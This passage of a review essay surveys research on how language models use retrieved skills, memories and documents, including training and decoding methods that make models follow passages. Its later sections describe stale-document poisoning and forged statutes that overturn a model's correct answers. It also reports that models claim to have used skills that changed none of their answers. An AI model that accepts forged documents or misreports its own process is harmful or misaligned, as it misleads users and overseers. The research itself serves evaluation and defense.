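Models also learn methods from documents during training. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had raised or lowered the probability of a model's answers (*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2024). They tested two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, each on 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope between two points.

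The answers to the factual questions often appeared in the 500 most influential documents (for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger), but the answers to the mathematical questions almost never did. The influential documents for the mathematical questions instead often demonstrated a procedure in formulas or code, and a document that influenced one slope question tended to influence other slope questions with different numbers.

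The estimates rely on several approximations and cover only a sample of the training data. Still, they suggest that these models had learned general procedures from documents instead of memorising solutions. A retrieved method may therefore resemble one the model has already learned.

### Turning a manual into written methods

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Context to Skills*, built a system called Ctx2Skill that writes skills for CL-bench, the benchmark whose tasks depend on long expert-written contexts. Frozen models play five roles in each round:

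1. The Challenger reads the context and writes five practice tasks, each with a list of requirements.
2. The Reasoner attempts the tasks using the context and its current skills.
3. The Judge grades the answers by CL-bench's own all-or-nothing standard.
4. The Proposer looks for patterns in the failures and works out what the skills leave out or get wrong.
5. The Generator rewrites the skills to fix this.

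A second Proposer and Generator study the solved tasks and make the Challenger's next tasks harder. After five rounds there are five versions of the skills, but the last is often not the best, because the practice tasks become extreme and the skills too specialised. So the system keeps the worst failure and the easiest success from each round, tries every version of the skills on these tasks, and chooses the version with the highest score:

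score = (hard tasks solved + 1) / (hard tasks + 1) × (easy tasks solved + 1) / (easy tasks + 1)

With five hard and five easy tasks, a version that solves three of each scores 4/6 × 4/6 = 0.44. A version that solves one hard task and all five easy ones also solves six tasks, but it scores only 2/6 × 6/6 = 0.33.

The same model then answers the real benchmark tasks with the chosen skills placed before the context. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

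| Model | Context only | With skills written in one pass | With Ctx2Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.1 | 12.3 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.1 | 22.1 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2 | 19.1 | 21.4 |

Skills written in one pass sometimes hurt performance, lowering GPT-4.1's score on rule systems from 14.8% to 12.3%. Further practice could also make skills worse. GPT-4.1 scored 15.9% with the skills from the first round and 14.7% with those from the fifth.

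The full context stayed in the prompt throughout, so the skills added no new information and helped by selecting and organising what was already there. The model could already produce the methods in the skills, because it had written them itself. Even without skills, GPT-5.1 did slightly better at high reasoning effort, so more reasoning can produce part of the same gain. GPT-5.1 was also the judge during both practice and the final test, so the skills may partly describe what that judge scores highly.

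### Lessons from past attempts

An agent can also write methods from its own experience. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model judges after each task whether the agent succeeded, then writes a few short lessons. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. Before a new task, the system searches for lessons from similar tasks and adds them to the agent's instructions. One lesson began as advice to look for navigation links and developed into advice to cross-check results against the task's requirements.

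On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the stored lessons raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 40.5% to 48.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 46.7% to 53.9%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 41.7% to 46.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software projects, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 34.2% to 38.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0% to 57.4%. The system worked even though the model judged its own attempts correctly only 72.7% of the time in the part of WebArena where the researchers checked.

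Adding lessons from failures also helped Gemini 2.5 Flash on the shopping tasks, raising its score from 46.5% with lessons from successes alone to 49.7%. Adding failures to another system, which stores successful routines, lowered the score from 44.4% to 42.2%. That system also slightly lowered Claude's overall score, from 41.7% to 40.8%.

Many WebArena tasks share a website, so some lessons may just record where things are on that site. Ouyang and colleagues also tested the system on unfamiliar kinds of websites in another benchmark, Mind2Web. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 36.6% of individual steps right with the lessons and 31.9% without them, but it completed only 1.6% of whole tasks with the lessons and 1.0% without.

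Deleting a lesson from an agent's notes can show what it contributes. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that explored a simulated world for 30 hours and kept notes. Almost all of them discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produces extra building blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's notes, it built two towers on average instead of six, while its scores on three other goals stayed the same. The agent evidently didn't rediscover the technique reliably in the one-hour test runs, so the note led it to use a method it would not otherwise have used in that time. However, the note also contained a fact about how that world works.

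### Skills written by people

The largest of these tests uses skills that people wrote or selected. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 87 practical tasks, such as analysing laboratory data or detecting network intrusions, with and without relevant skills. A program checked the results. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent software. The table shows the range, in percent.

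| Model and agent software | Without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5 | 67.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0 | 61.2 |
| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 32.7 | 58.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OpenHands | 45.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 16.0 | 20.1 |

The average probably overstates how much a typical skill helps, because the researchers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics and operations research (9.7 points). Li and colleagues suggest that training covers the specialised procedures of some fields less well.

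On one intrusion-detection task, agents succeeded in none of 54 attempts without the skill and in 44 of 54 (81.5%) with it, across 18 combinations with three attempts each. This is strong evidence that these agents would not have solved the task unaided. But the skills behind the largest gains often contained ready-made scripts, suitable settings and details of file formats. An agent that runs a supplied script may succeed without reasoning any differently.

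Success rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop, 7.4 points, is four fewer successes in 54 attempts, so chance could explain some of these cases. But the agents' records suggest that some skills hurt performance by prescribing an unnecessarily heavy procedure, replacing a better approach the model would have chosen itself, or directing it to software it couldn't debug. Very long skills added only 0.7 points on average, compared with about 20 for short and medium-length ones.

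Agents that had to write their own skills before starting the task scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than agents without skills in the three combinations tested. Sometimes the agents never opened the skills they had written, writing them took effort away from the task, or the skills were wrong but confidently worded. Ctx2Skill's self-written skills may have done better because the system tested them on practice tasks and put them directly in the prompt. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), however, found that model-written skills often beat handcrafted ones on a different set of workplace tasks.

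*When Skills Don't Help* (2026) proposes that skills may also matter less when the environment corrects mistakes. Across 180 runs on hacking exercises, success was 8.9 points higher with skills, but the margin of error ran from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 24.6, so the study can't establish whether the skills helped.

### Is a digest better than the full history?

When an agent writes lessons, it discards most of what happened. A simpler alternative is to keep the whole history in the context. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the similarly named CL-bench, compared the two approaches. Agents work through six series of related problems, from software repairs to poker against an opponent with exploitable habits. In one series, they answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names, and the tables change halfway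 through.

The benchmark compares each system with a copy of itself that starts every problem afresh:

gain = (average reward with history − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without)

If an agent averages 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, it gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25%. A separate reward score compares every system with GPT-5.4 without history. The table shows some current standings from Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, which lists no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7.

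| What the system keeps | Model | Reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.196 | 0.241 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| Extracted memories (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 0.148 | 0.224 |
| The model's own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.132 | 0.182 |
| The model's own notes | GPT-5.4 | 0.104 | 0.156 |
| A growing playbook (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 0.066 | 0.077 |

Keeping the full history gives the best reward with both models, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 has the higher gain. Its lower reward means that it also does worse without any history, so it has more room to improve. The difference in gain is small compared with the margins of error in the original paper, where the two systems tied.

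The best systems achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. Asawa and colleagues found that memory systems often stored false generalisations and outdated beliefs, and that agents kept early mistakes even when feedback contradicted them. This resembles reversion, except that the old rule comes from the agent's own notes.

Other results favor digests. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned the same past attempts into either cleaned-up records or skills. Agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with skills, 55.9% with records and 59.1% with neither. The records often made agents run out of time. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), replacing an active memory with a long context cut success from over 80% to about 45% on the MemoryArena benchmark. Which approach works better probably depends on how long the history is and how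 much of it is relevant to the next task.

These comparisons provide little evidence about new methods, because much of what an agent learns in Continual Learning Bench is facts about one database or one opponent, which it applies using abilities it already has.

### A new method or a reminder?

When a stored method improves results, the model may have acquired a way of reasoning that it lacked, or the text may have prompted one that it already had. Jiang and colleagues used a language model to classify how skills changed what agents did. By that classification, skills mostly provided a usable procedure, order of steps or checklist (65.7%) and rarely supplied missing knowledge (4.5%). Failures in setting up the software fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%, while errors in the algorithm itself fell only from 8.3% to 7.4%.

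That pattern fits the second reading, since the agents mainly became more reliable at routine steps. But the categories don't settle the question, because a procedure entirely new to the model would also count as a usable procedure.

Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, came closer to separating the two readings by changing one part of a skill at a time. They gave 12 models 300 logic problems with invented words. For example, if Max is a blick and every blick is a dax, is Max a dax? Longer problems require up to ten such steps and include distracting chains that lead to the opposite answer. The correct skill describes *forward chaining*, or starting from the given facts and applying the rules in their stated direction. The table shows approximate accuracy in percent.

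| Skill supplied | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 39 | 100 |
| Correct method | 81 | 88 | 99 |
| Correct method under another name | 79 | 82 | 99 |
| Different method under the correct name | 28 | 46 | 100 |
| Method from another field | 29 | 41 | 99 |
| Method that also allows reversed rules | 79 | 85 | 81 |

For the two GPT-5.4 models, the gain came from the content of the method rather than the extra text, since skills with the same layout but different content barely helped. A third model, Qwen2.5 14B, gained 17 points, while the other nine changed by five points or less. On competition mathematics, the correct skill changed accuracy by no more than three points for any of the six models tested.

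The two GPT-5.4 models probably didn't learn forward chaining from the page. It is a textbook method, and GPT-5-mini solved every problem without the skill. Guessing would score about 50%, since half the answers are true and half are false. The GPT-5.4 models' scores of 29% and 39% therefore suggest that they were following the distracting chains or failing to give a usable answer, rather than guessing because they didn't know how to apply a rule. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned equivalent procedures in training.

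Asking a model whether it used a skill is also unreliable. Models nearly always reported using the correct skill, even when removing it changed none of their answers.

### What an experiment has to control for

To separate the two readings, an experimenter can replace the method with other texts and see how much of the gain remains:

| Replacement text | What it would mean if the gain remained |
|---|---|
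| Text of equal length without a method | Extra text or extra computation was enough |
| The facts and settings from the skill, without its steps | The model lacked information, not a method |
| Only the name of the method | The model already knew the method |

Li and colleagues say that SkillsBench still lacks the first control. *AgenticSTS* (2026) includes a similar control for a game-playing agent, replacing human-written skills with texts that a program fills in from a template. Jiang and colleagues tried a short plan based only on the task's instructions. On 26 tasks, agents succeeded 47.7% of the time with the plan and 79.2% with a full skill, so a brief procedure does not always work as well as a full skill. But the skills seem to have come from earlier attempts at the same tasks, and could have contained parts of a solution.

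The experimenter also has to give the model many attempts without the retrieved document. If the model uses the method in one of 30 such attempts, it was already capable of the method, and the document only makes it use the method more often.

A method that contradicts standard practice is a stronger test, because the model's usual approach would give a different answer. The skill in the last row of the table of logic results comes close to this. It permits the invalid inference from "every blick is a dax" and "Max is a dax" to "Max is a blick". Most models did about as well as with the correct skill, but GPT-5-mini fell from 100% to 81%. This drop shows that a document can displace a method as well as prompt one. However, the inference is a common human fallacy that GPT-5-mini had surely met in training, so the method was not new to it.

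A fairer test would use a method that is unusual but harmless. Suppose a retrieved page tells a tenancy office's staff to check declarations from newest to oldest, stop at the first void one and report it. In a file with two void declarations, a model that follows the page reports the later one, while a model that starts with the oldest reports the earlier one. If the model follows the page on many new files and never works this way without it, the page has changed its method.

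The model would still be using steps it already knew, in a new order. To show that a document had supplied a method the model could not otherwise use, researchers would need to search its training data for the method, as Ruis and colleagues searched for procedures, or train a model on data that left the method out.

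## Can a model be made to reason from the document, and at what cost?

The easiest way to make a model rely on a retrieved document is to instruct it to in the prompt. The prompt can also tell the model to check when a rule took effect, as the legal hints did, and a date filter can remove the need to choose between versions of a rule. Stronger methods change how the model picks its words, or change its weights. All of these methods also make the model rely more on documents that are wrong.

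### Telling the model which source governs

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested prompts on ConFiQA, a set of questions whose passages replace true facts with false ones. One prompt included an instruction, presented the passage as a person's statement, and asked for that person's opinion. It raised the share of Qwen2-7B's answers that followed the passage from 24.0% to 58.0%, but lowered Llama-3-8B's from 35.8% to 32.7%.

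Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, measured how much such an instruction affects a model's answer. They either reversed the instruction, telling the model to ignore the passage, or kept it and swapped in an unrelated passage. In six models with up to 14 billion parameters, swapping the passage changed the probability of the model's answer far more than reversing the instruction did. But reversing the instruction still changed the odds between the passage's answer and the remembered one, by a factor of about 4 in one model and about 4,400 in another. Because the effect varies so much, a developer can't assume that a prompt that works on one model will work on another.

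### Counting the document twice

*Context-aware decoding* leaves the prompt and the weights alone and changes how the program picks each token. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model with and without the document and combine the two scores for each candidate:

adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with the document − a × score without it

The number a sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a = 1 and the next word determines whether the model applies the new rule on tenants' objections or the old one.

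| Candidate | With the document | Without it | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rule | 1.0 | −1 | 2 × 1.0 − (−1) = 3 |
| Old rule | 1.5 | 3 | 2 × 1.5 − 3 = 0 |

The document moves the new rule from 4 points behind the old rule to half a point behind, and the adjustment adds the same 3.5 points again. If these two rules are the only candidates, the old rule has a probability of 62% before the adjustment and the new rule has 95% after it. In terms of Bayes' rule, the adjustment counts the document's evidence twice. This corrects a model that gives documents too little weight, but it distorts the results of a model that already weighs them properly.

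The early results fit that reading. On passages with swapped names, the share of LLaMA 30B's answers that matched the passage rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. FLAN-T5 11B already followed the passage most of the time, and its share rose only from 73.0% to 77.1%. Its score on unaltered passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%, which Shi and colleagues attribute to its earlier training on the same questions.

Context-aware decoding can do harm even when the document and the model's memory agree. Suppose the right answer scores 4 with or without the passage, while another name in the passage scores 2 with it and −1 without it. The adjusted scores are 4 and 5, so the wrong name wins because the passage raised its score. Across the six models that Lee and colleagues tested, the method raised test scores by 7.8 points on passages with false facts but lowered them by 2.1 points on ordinary passages, where it turned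 7.1% of the right answers wrong.

Their own method makes two comparisons, one with a reversed instruction and one with an unrelated passage, and gives the first more weight. Reversing the instruction changes little when both sources agree, so that comparison mainly affects answers where they conflict. The method gained 7.2 points on the false passages and 0.8 on the ordinary ones, but it turned 3.7% of the right answers wrong.

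Both studies scored final answers or summaries, and Lee and colleagues switched off long reasoning in the models that offered it. Some of their questions still needed several facts, such as those in HotpotQA, where the answer depends on two paragraphs. Context-aware decoding lowered the HotpotQA score from 63.5 to 60.8, and the newer method left it almost unchanged at 63.8.

The method may also help less in a long chain of reasoning, because even in the run without the document, the model still sees the steps it has already written. Once it has written that an email is enough, both runs include that premise, and the difference between them shrinks. The method could therefore help a model adopt the new Section 574b but do little to help it work out that M met the deadline.

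### Rewarding answers that follow the passage

Fine-tuning on counterfactual examples did little for premises that contradict common knowledge. *Context-DPO* trains on contrasts instead. In one example, the passage makes the footballer Bobby Moore an American citizen and Željko Komšić the president of the United States. Asked who leads Moore's country, a faithful chain of reasoning ends with Komšić and a stubborn one with Charles III. Training increases this quantity:

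log (probability of the faithful chain, now / before) − log (probability of the stubborn chain, now / before)

If the faithful chain's probability rises from 10% to 20% and the stubborn chain's falls from 40% to 20%, the result is log 2 − log 0.5, or about 1.39. The table shows the percentage of ConFiQA answers that followed the passage; the prompt is the one described above.

| Model and questions | No help | Prompt | Trained |
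|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, single fact | 24.0 | 58.0 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2-7B, several hops, one false fact | 21.7 | 43.3 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B, several hops, all facts false | 10.0 | 31.0 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, single fact | 35.8 | 32.7 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, several hops, one false fact | 30.6 | 24.0 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, several hops, all facts false | 21.7 | 13.0 | 48.9 |

The improvement seems to depend on the contrast, since training on the faithful chains alone raised Qwen2-7B's first score only to 24.8%. The gains on multi-hop questions are large, and they carried over to MQuAKE, where Qwen2-7B improved from 71.3% to 81.8% with five worked examples in the prompt. However, the scores are based on final answers, so they don't show whether the intermediate steps were right.

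Bi and colleagues looked for side effects with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and found changes of little more than two points. They recommend making this training standard practice. But every training example rewards the model for preferring a false passage to a true memory, so a model that has learned this well should accept a forged statute as readily as a real one. TruthfulQA can't detect this harm, the most likely one, because it supplies no documents.

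Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, tried to make the choice between the retrieved passage and the model's own knowledge depend on the case. Their system, TCR, estimates whether the passage is on topic, whether it is factually consistent, and whether the model could answer without it. It feeds these three estimates to the frozen model through a short prefix of trained vectors. With TCR and a single web page as context, Llama-3-8B answered 54.8% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 51.2% for the best rival system.

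TCR's results on misleading passages are hard to interpret because the abstract and the results table, as printed, contradict each other. According to the abstract, TCR cut by 29.3 points the rate at which these passages override the model's knowledge. In the table, the corresponding measure rises from 19.5 to 61.9 on one test, in a column whose heading marks lower values as better. The heading may be reversed. The evaluation also scored only the model's answers, not its reasoning.

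Amended law is a difficult case for this design. The model switched to the passage's answer only 4% of the time when the estimate of whether it could answer unaided was above 0.7, compared with about 42% when the estimate was below 0.3. Ye and colleagues suggest trusting the model's memory when the estimate is above 0.7. A model that has read thousands of pages about the signature requirement would be confident in it and keep it.

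### Training a model to revise and to hold still

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to training the reasoning itself. Its benchmark, BeliefTrack, gives a model a list of possible rules and then evidence over several turns, and the model has to name every rule that is still possible. Suppose the candidates are "the numbers ascend" and "the sum is greater than 10", and the model is told that 3, 8, 1 satisfies the hidden rule. That eliminates the first candidate. If a later turn corrects this, so that 3, 8, 1 does not satisfy the rule after all, the model has to eliminate the second candidate and restore the first. In a second set of problems, the model has to name the possible faults in an electrical circuit.

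In training, the model earned a reward for each list:

reward = number of candidates in both its list and the correct list / number in either list

A model that lists B, C and D when the right list is A, B and C scores 2/4, or 0.5. The table shows the percentage of circuit problems that Qwen3.5-9B failed at least once in several runs.

| Failure | No help | Prompt | Trained on rule problems | Trained on circuit problems |
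|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned a correct list without new evidence | 43.2 | 47.4 | 20.0 | 12.1 |
| Missed a correction | 62.7 | 63.5 | 21.4 | 15.9 |
| Changed a correct list because of irrelevant text | 95.4 | 81.4 | 34.9 | 16.3 |

The prompt, which explained how to track the evidence, hardly helped with the first two failures. Training on rule problems also helped with circuits, so what the model learned wasn't limited to one kind of puzzle. The model also got better at ignoring irrelevant text, even though the training contained none. That result rests on only 43 problems.

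The experiment does test reasoning over several steps, and revising a conclusion after a correction is close to what a model must do when a statute is amended. But the researchers excluded the model's memory from the test, so nothing in the evidence contradicts what the model learned in training. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the same reward would stop a model from reverting to an old statute. Evidence is also much easier to distinguish from irrelevant text here than in a conversation, and Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters too much could ignore legitimate corrections.

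### Following a rule where it doesn't belong

FakeContext-Bench measures the opposite error. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe 3,500 prompts in which a user presents a false theory, works through examples that follow it, and then asks about the real world. In one, the user calculates force as mass times final speed divided by time. The question concerns a real object of 4 kg that accelerates from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds:

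by the user's theory: 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons

by ordinary physics: 4 × (18 − 12) / 3 = 8 newtons

Of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers that matched one of the two rules, 55.1% matched the real one. For the other five commercial and open models, the share ranged from 13.6% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) to 44.8% (Kimi K3). Li and colleagues scored only the final answers.

These figures probably exaggerate how readily the models accept the user's theory. The question asks for the object's "actual average net force", the same words the theory used to define its invented force, so a model could reasonably treat the question as the next exercise in the series.

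Comparing different kinds of training on the same prompts avoids much of that problem. MetaICL trains a model to infer a task from examples, and Symbol Tuning does the same with arbitrary symbols as labels. J-ICL, the researchers' own method, trains on a mix of cases where the demonstrated rule applies and cases where it doesn't. The table gives each model's score on a test of learning from valid examples, then its share of real-rule answers on FakeContext-Bench, in percent.

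| Training | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 72.3 / 24.1 | 64.3 / 20.5 |
| MetaICL | 74.0 / 22.3 | 68.0 / 4.3 |
| Symbol Tuning | 77.2 / 8.3 | 64.7 / 20.3 |
| J-ICL | 78.4 / 36.9 | 69.3 / 43.3 |

Training that only rewards following the context can thus make a model much worse at detecting when it shouldn't. J-ICL improved both scores on these models, so one-sided training data causes part of the trade-off. But on the smaller Qwen3-4B, J-ICL did not change the second score, and even the best of the trained models still chose the false theory more often than the real rule.

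### Documents that used to be right

A retrieval system is more likely to return an old guideline than an invented theory of force. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official advice had been reversed. They counted how often one outdated document turned a model's right answer into a wrong one.

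With a neutral heading and no instruction to follow the document, an outdated document overturned 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's right answers on the medical questions and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. The lower rates are the fairer measure of the models' judgment because they don't reflect compliance with that instruction. Better memory did not protect GPT-5.5, which had answered 83 of the medical questions correctly but changed 74 of those answers when given an outdated document. The documents were very short and the questions asked for a recommendation, so the study tests answers rather than longer reasoning.

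The same instruction was extremely useful when the document was current. Qwen2.5-7B knew 51 of the 87 medical answers from memory and got 86 right with current documents. With outdated ones it kept only 12 of the 51. Assume that outdated documents never help with the other 36, and let s be the share of retrieved documents that are current. Following them beats memory when:

86 × s + 12 × (1 − s) > 51

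This holds if s is above about 53%. Llama-3.1-70B answered 64 questions correctly from memory, got all 87 right with current documents and still got 6 right with outdated ones, so its threshold is about 72%. The more questions a model can answer from memory, the more reliable the collection has to be for following the documents to improve accuracy. For an amendment passed after the training cutoff, the model's answer from memory is always wrong, so following the document improves accuracy even if the collection is unreliable.

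### Deference or resistance?

That last case is the best argument for deferring to the document. The operator who chose the documents may know what has changed, and a user can check a cited page but not the model's memory. The argument against is that models are also given documents that are outdated, mistaken or forged, often on subjects where their memory is right.

A model can't tell from the text alone whether a document is true. A true report that emails are now valid may have the same wording as a forged one, and both contradict what the model learned in training. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark about users' changing opinions, distinguishes revision caused by new evidence from drift caused by the model's own bias. That distinction helps when a user merely insists, but a forged statute also looks like new evidence. A model that distrusts documents can also reject correct ones. When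 Ahmed and colleagues asked a Llama model whether recommendations were still current, it labelled all the outdated ones as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones.

Information about the document can help, because models respond to its apparent source. In the experiment with internet standards, Shah and colleagues also presented the faulty record as an unverified note from an automated tagger. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 then caught most of the outdated citations that the official-looking record had made them miss. But a document's stated source can be false, and in BeliefTrack the irrelevant remarks that claimed authority did the most damage.

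Showing a model the dates helps only a little. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document and dated the question either before or after the advice was reversed. Given only the dates, Qwen2.5-72B changed its answer as required in 6 of 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. This is somewhat reasonable, because age alone doesn't make a rule obsolete. A tenancy guide from 2023, for example, is out of date about Section 574b but still right about Section 568. Dates helped more when a program used them to rank the documents before the model saw them. With accurate dates, this reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, but wrong dates could favour the outdated document.

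The larger models did far better when the prompt also said when the old advice stopped applying. Qwen2.5-72B changed its answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47, or in all 50 when that information came in a small table. The 7B and 8B models improved much less. Given the end date, a model only has to compare two dates and choose between two answers, so this doesn't show that the models would use the right version throughout a longer argument.

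In the tenant's case, an operator could attach a note to the new Section 574b: "In force since January 1, 2025; the previous wording governs earlier objections." The operator has to base the note on its own records, such as the federal law gazette, and give it to the model separately from the retrieved page, because a forger could write the same sentence into the page.
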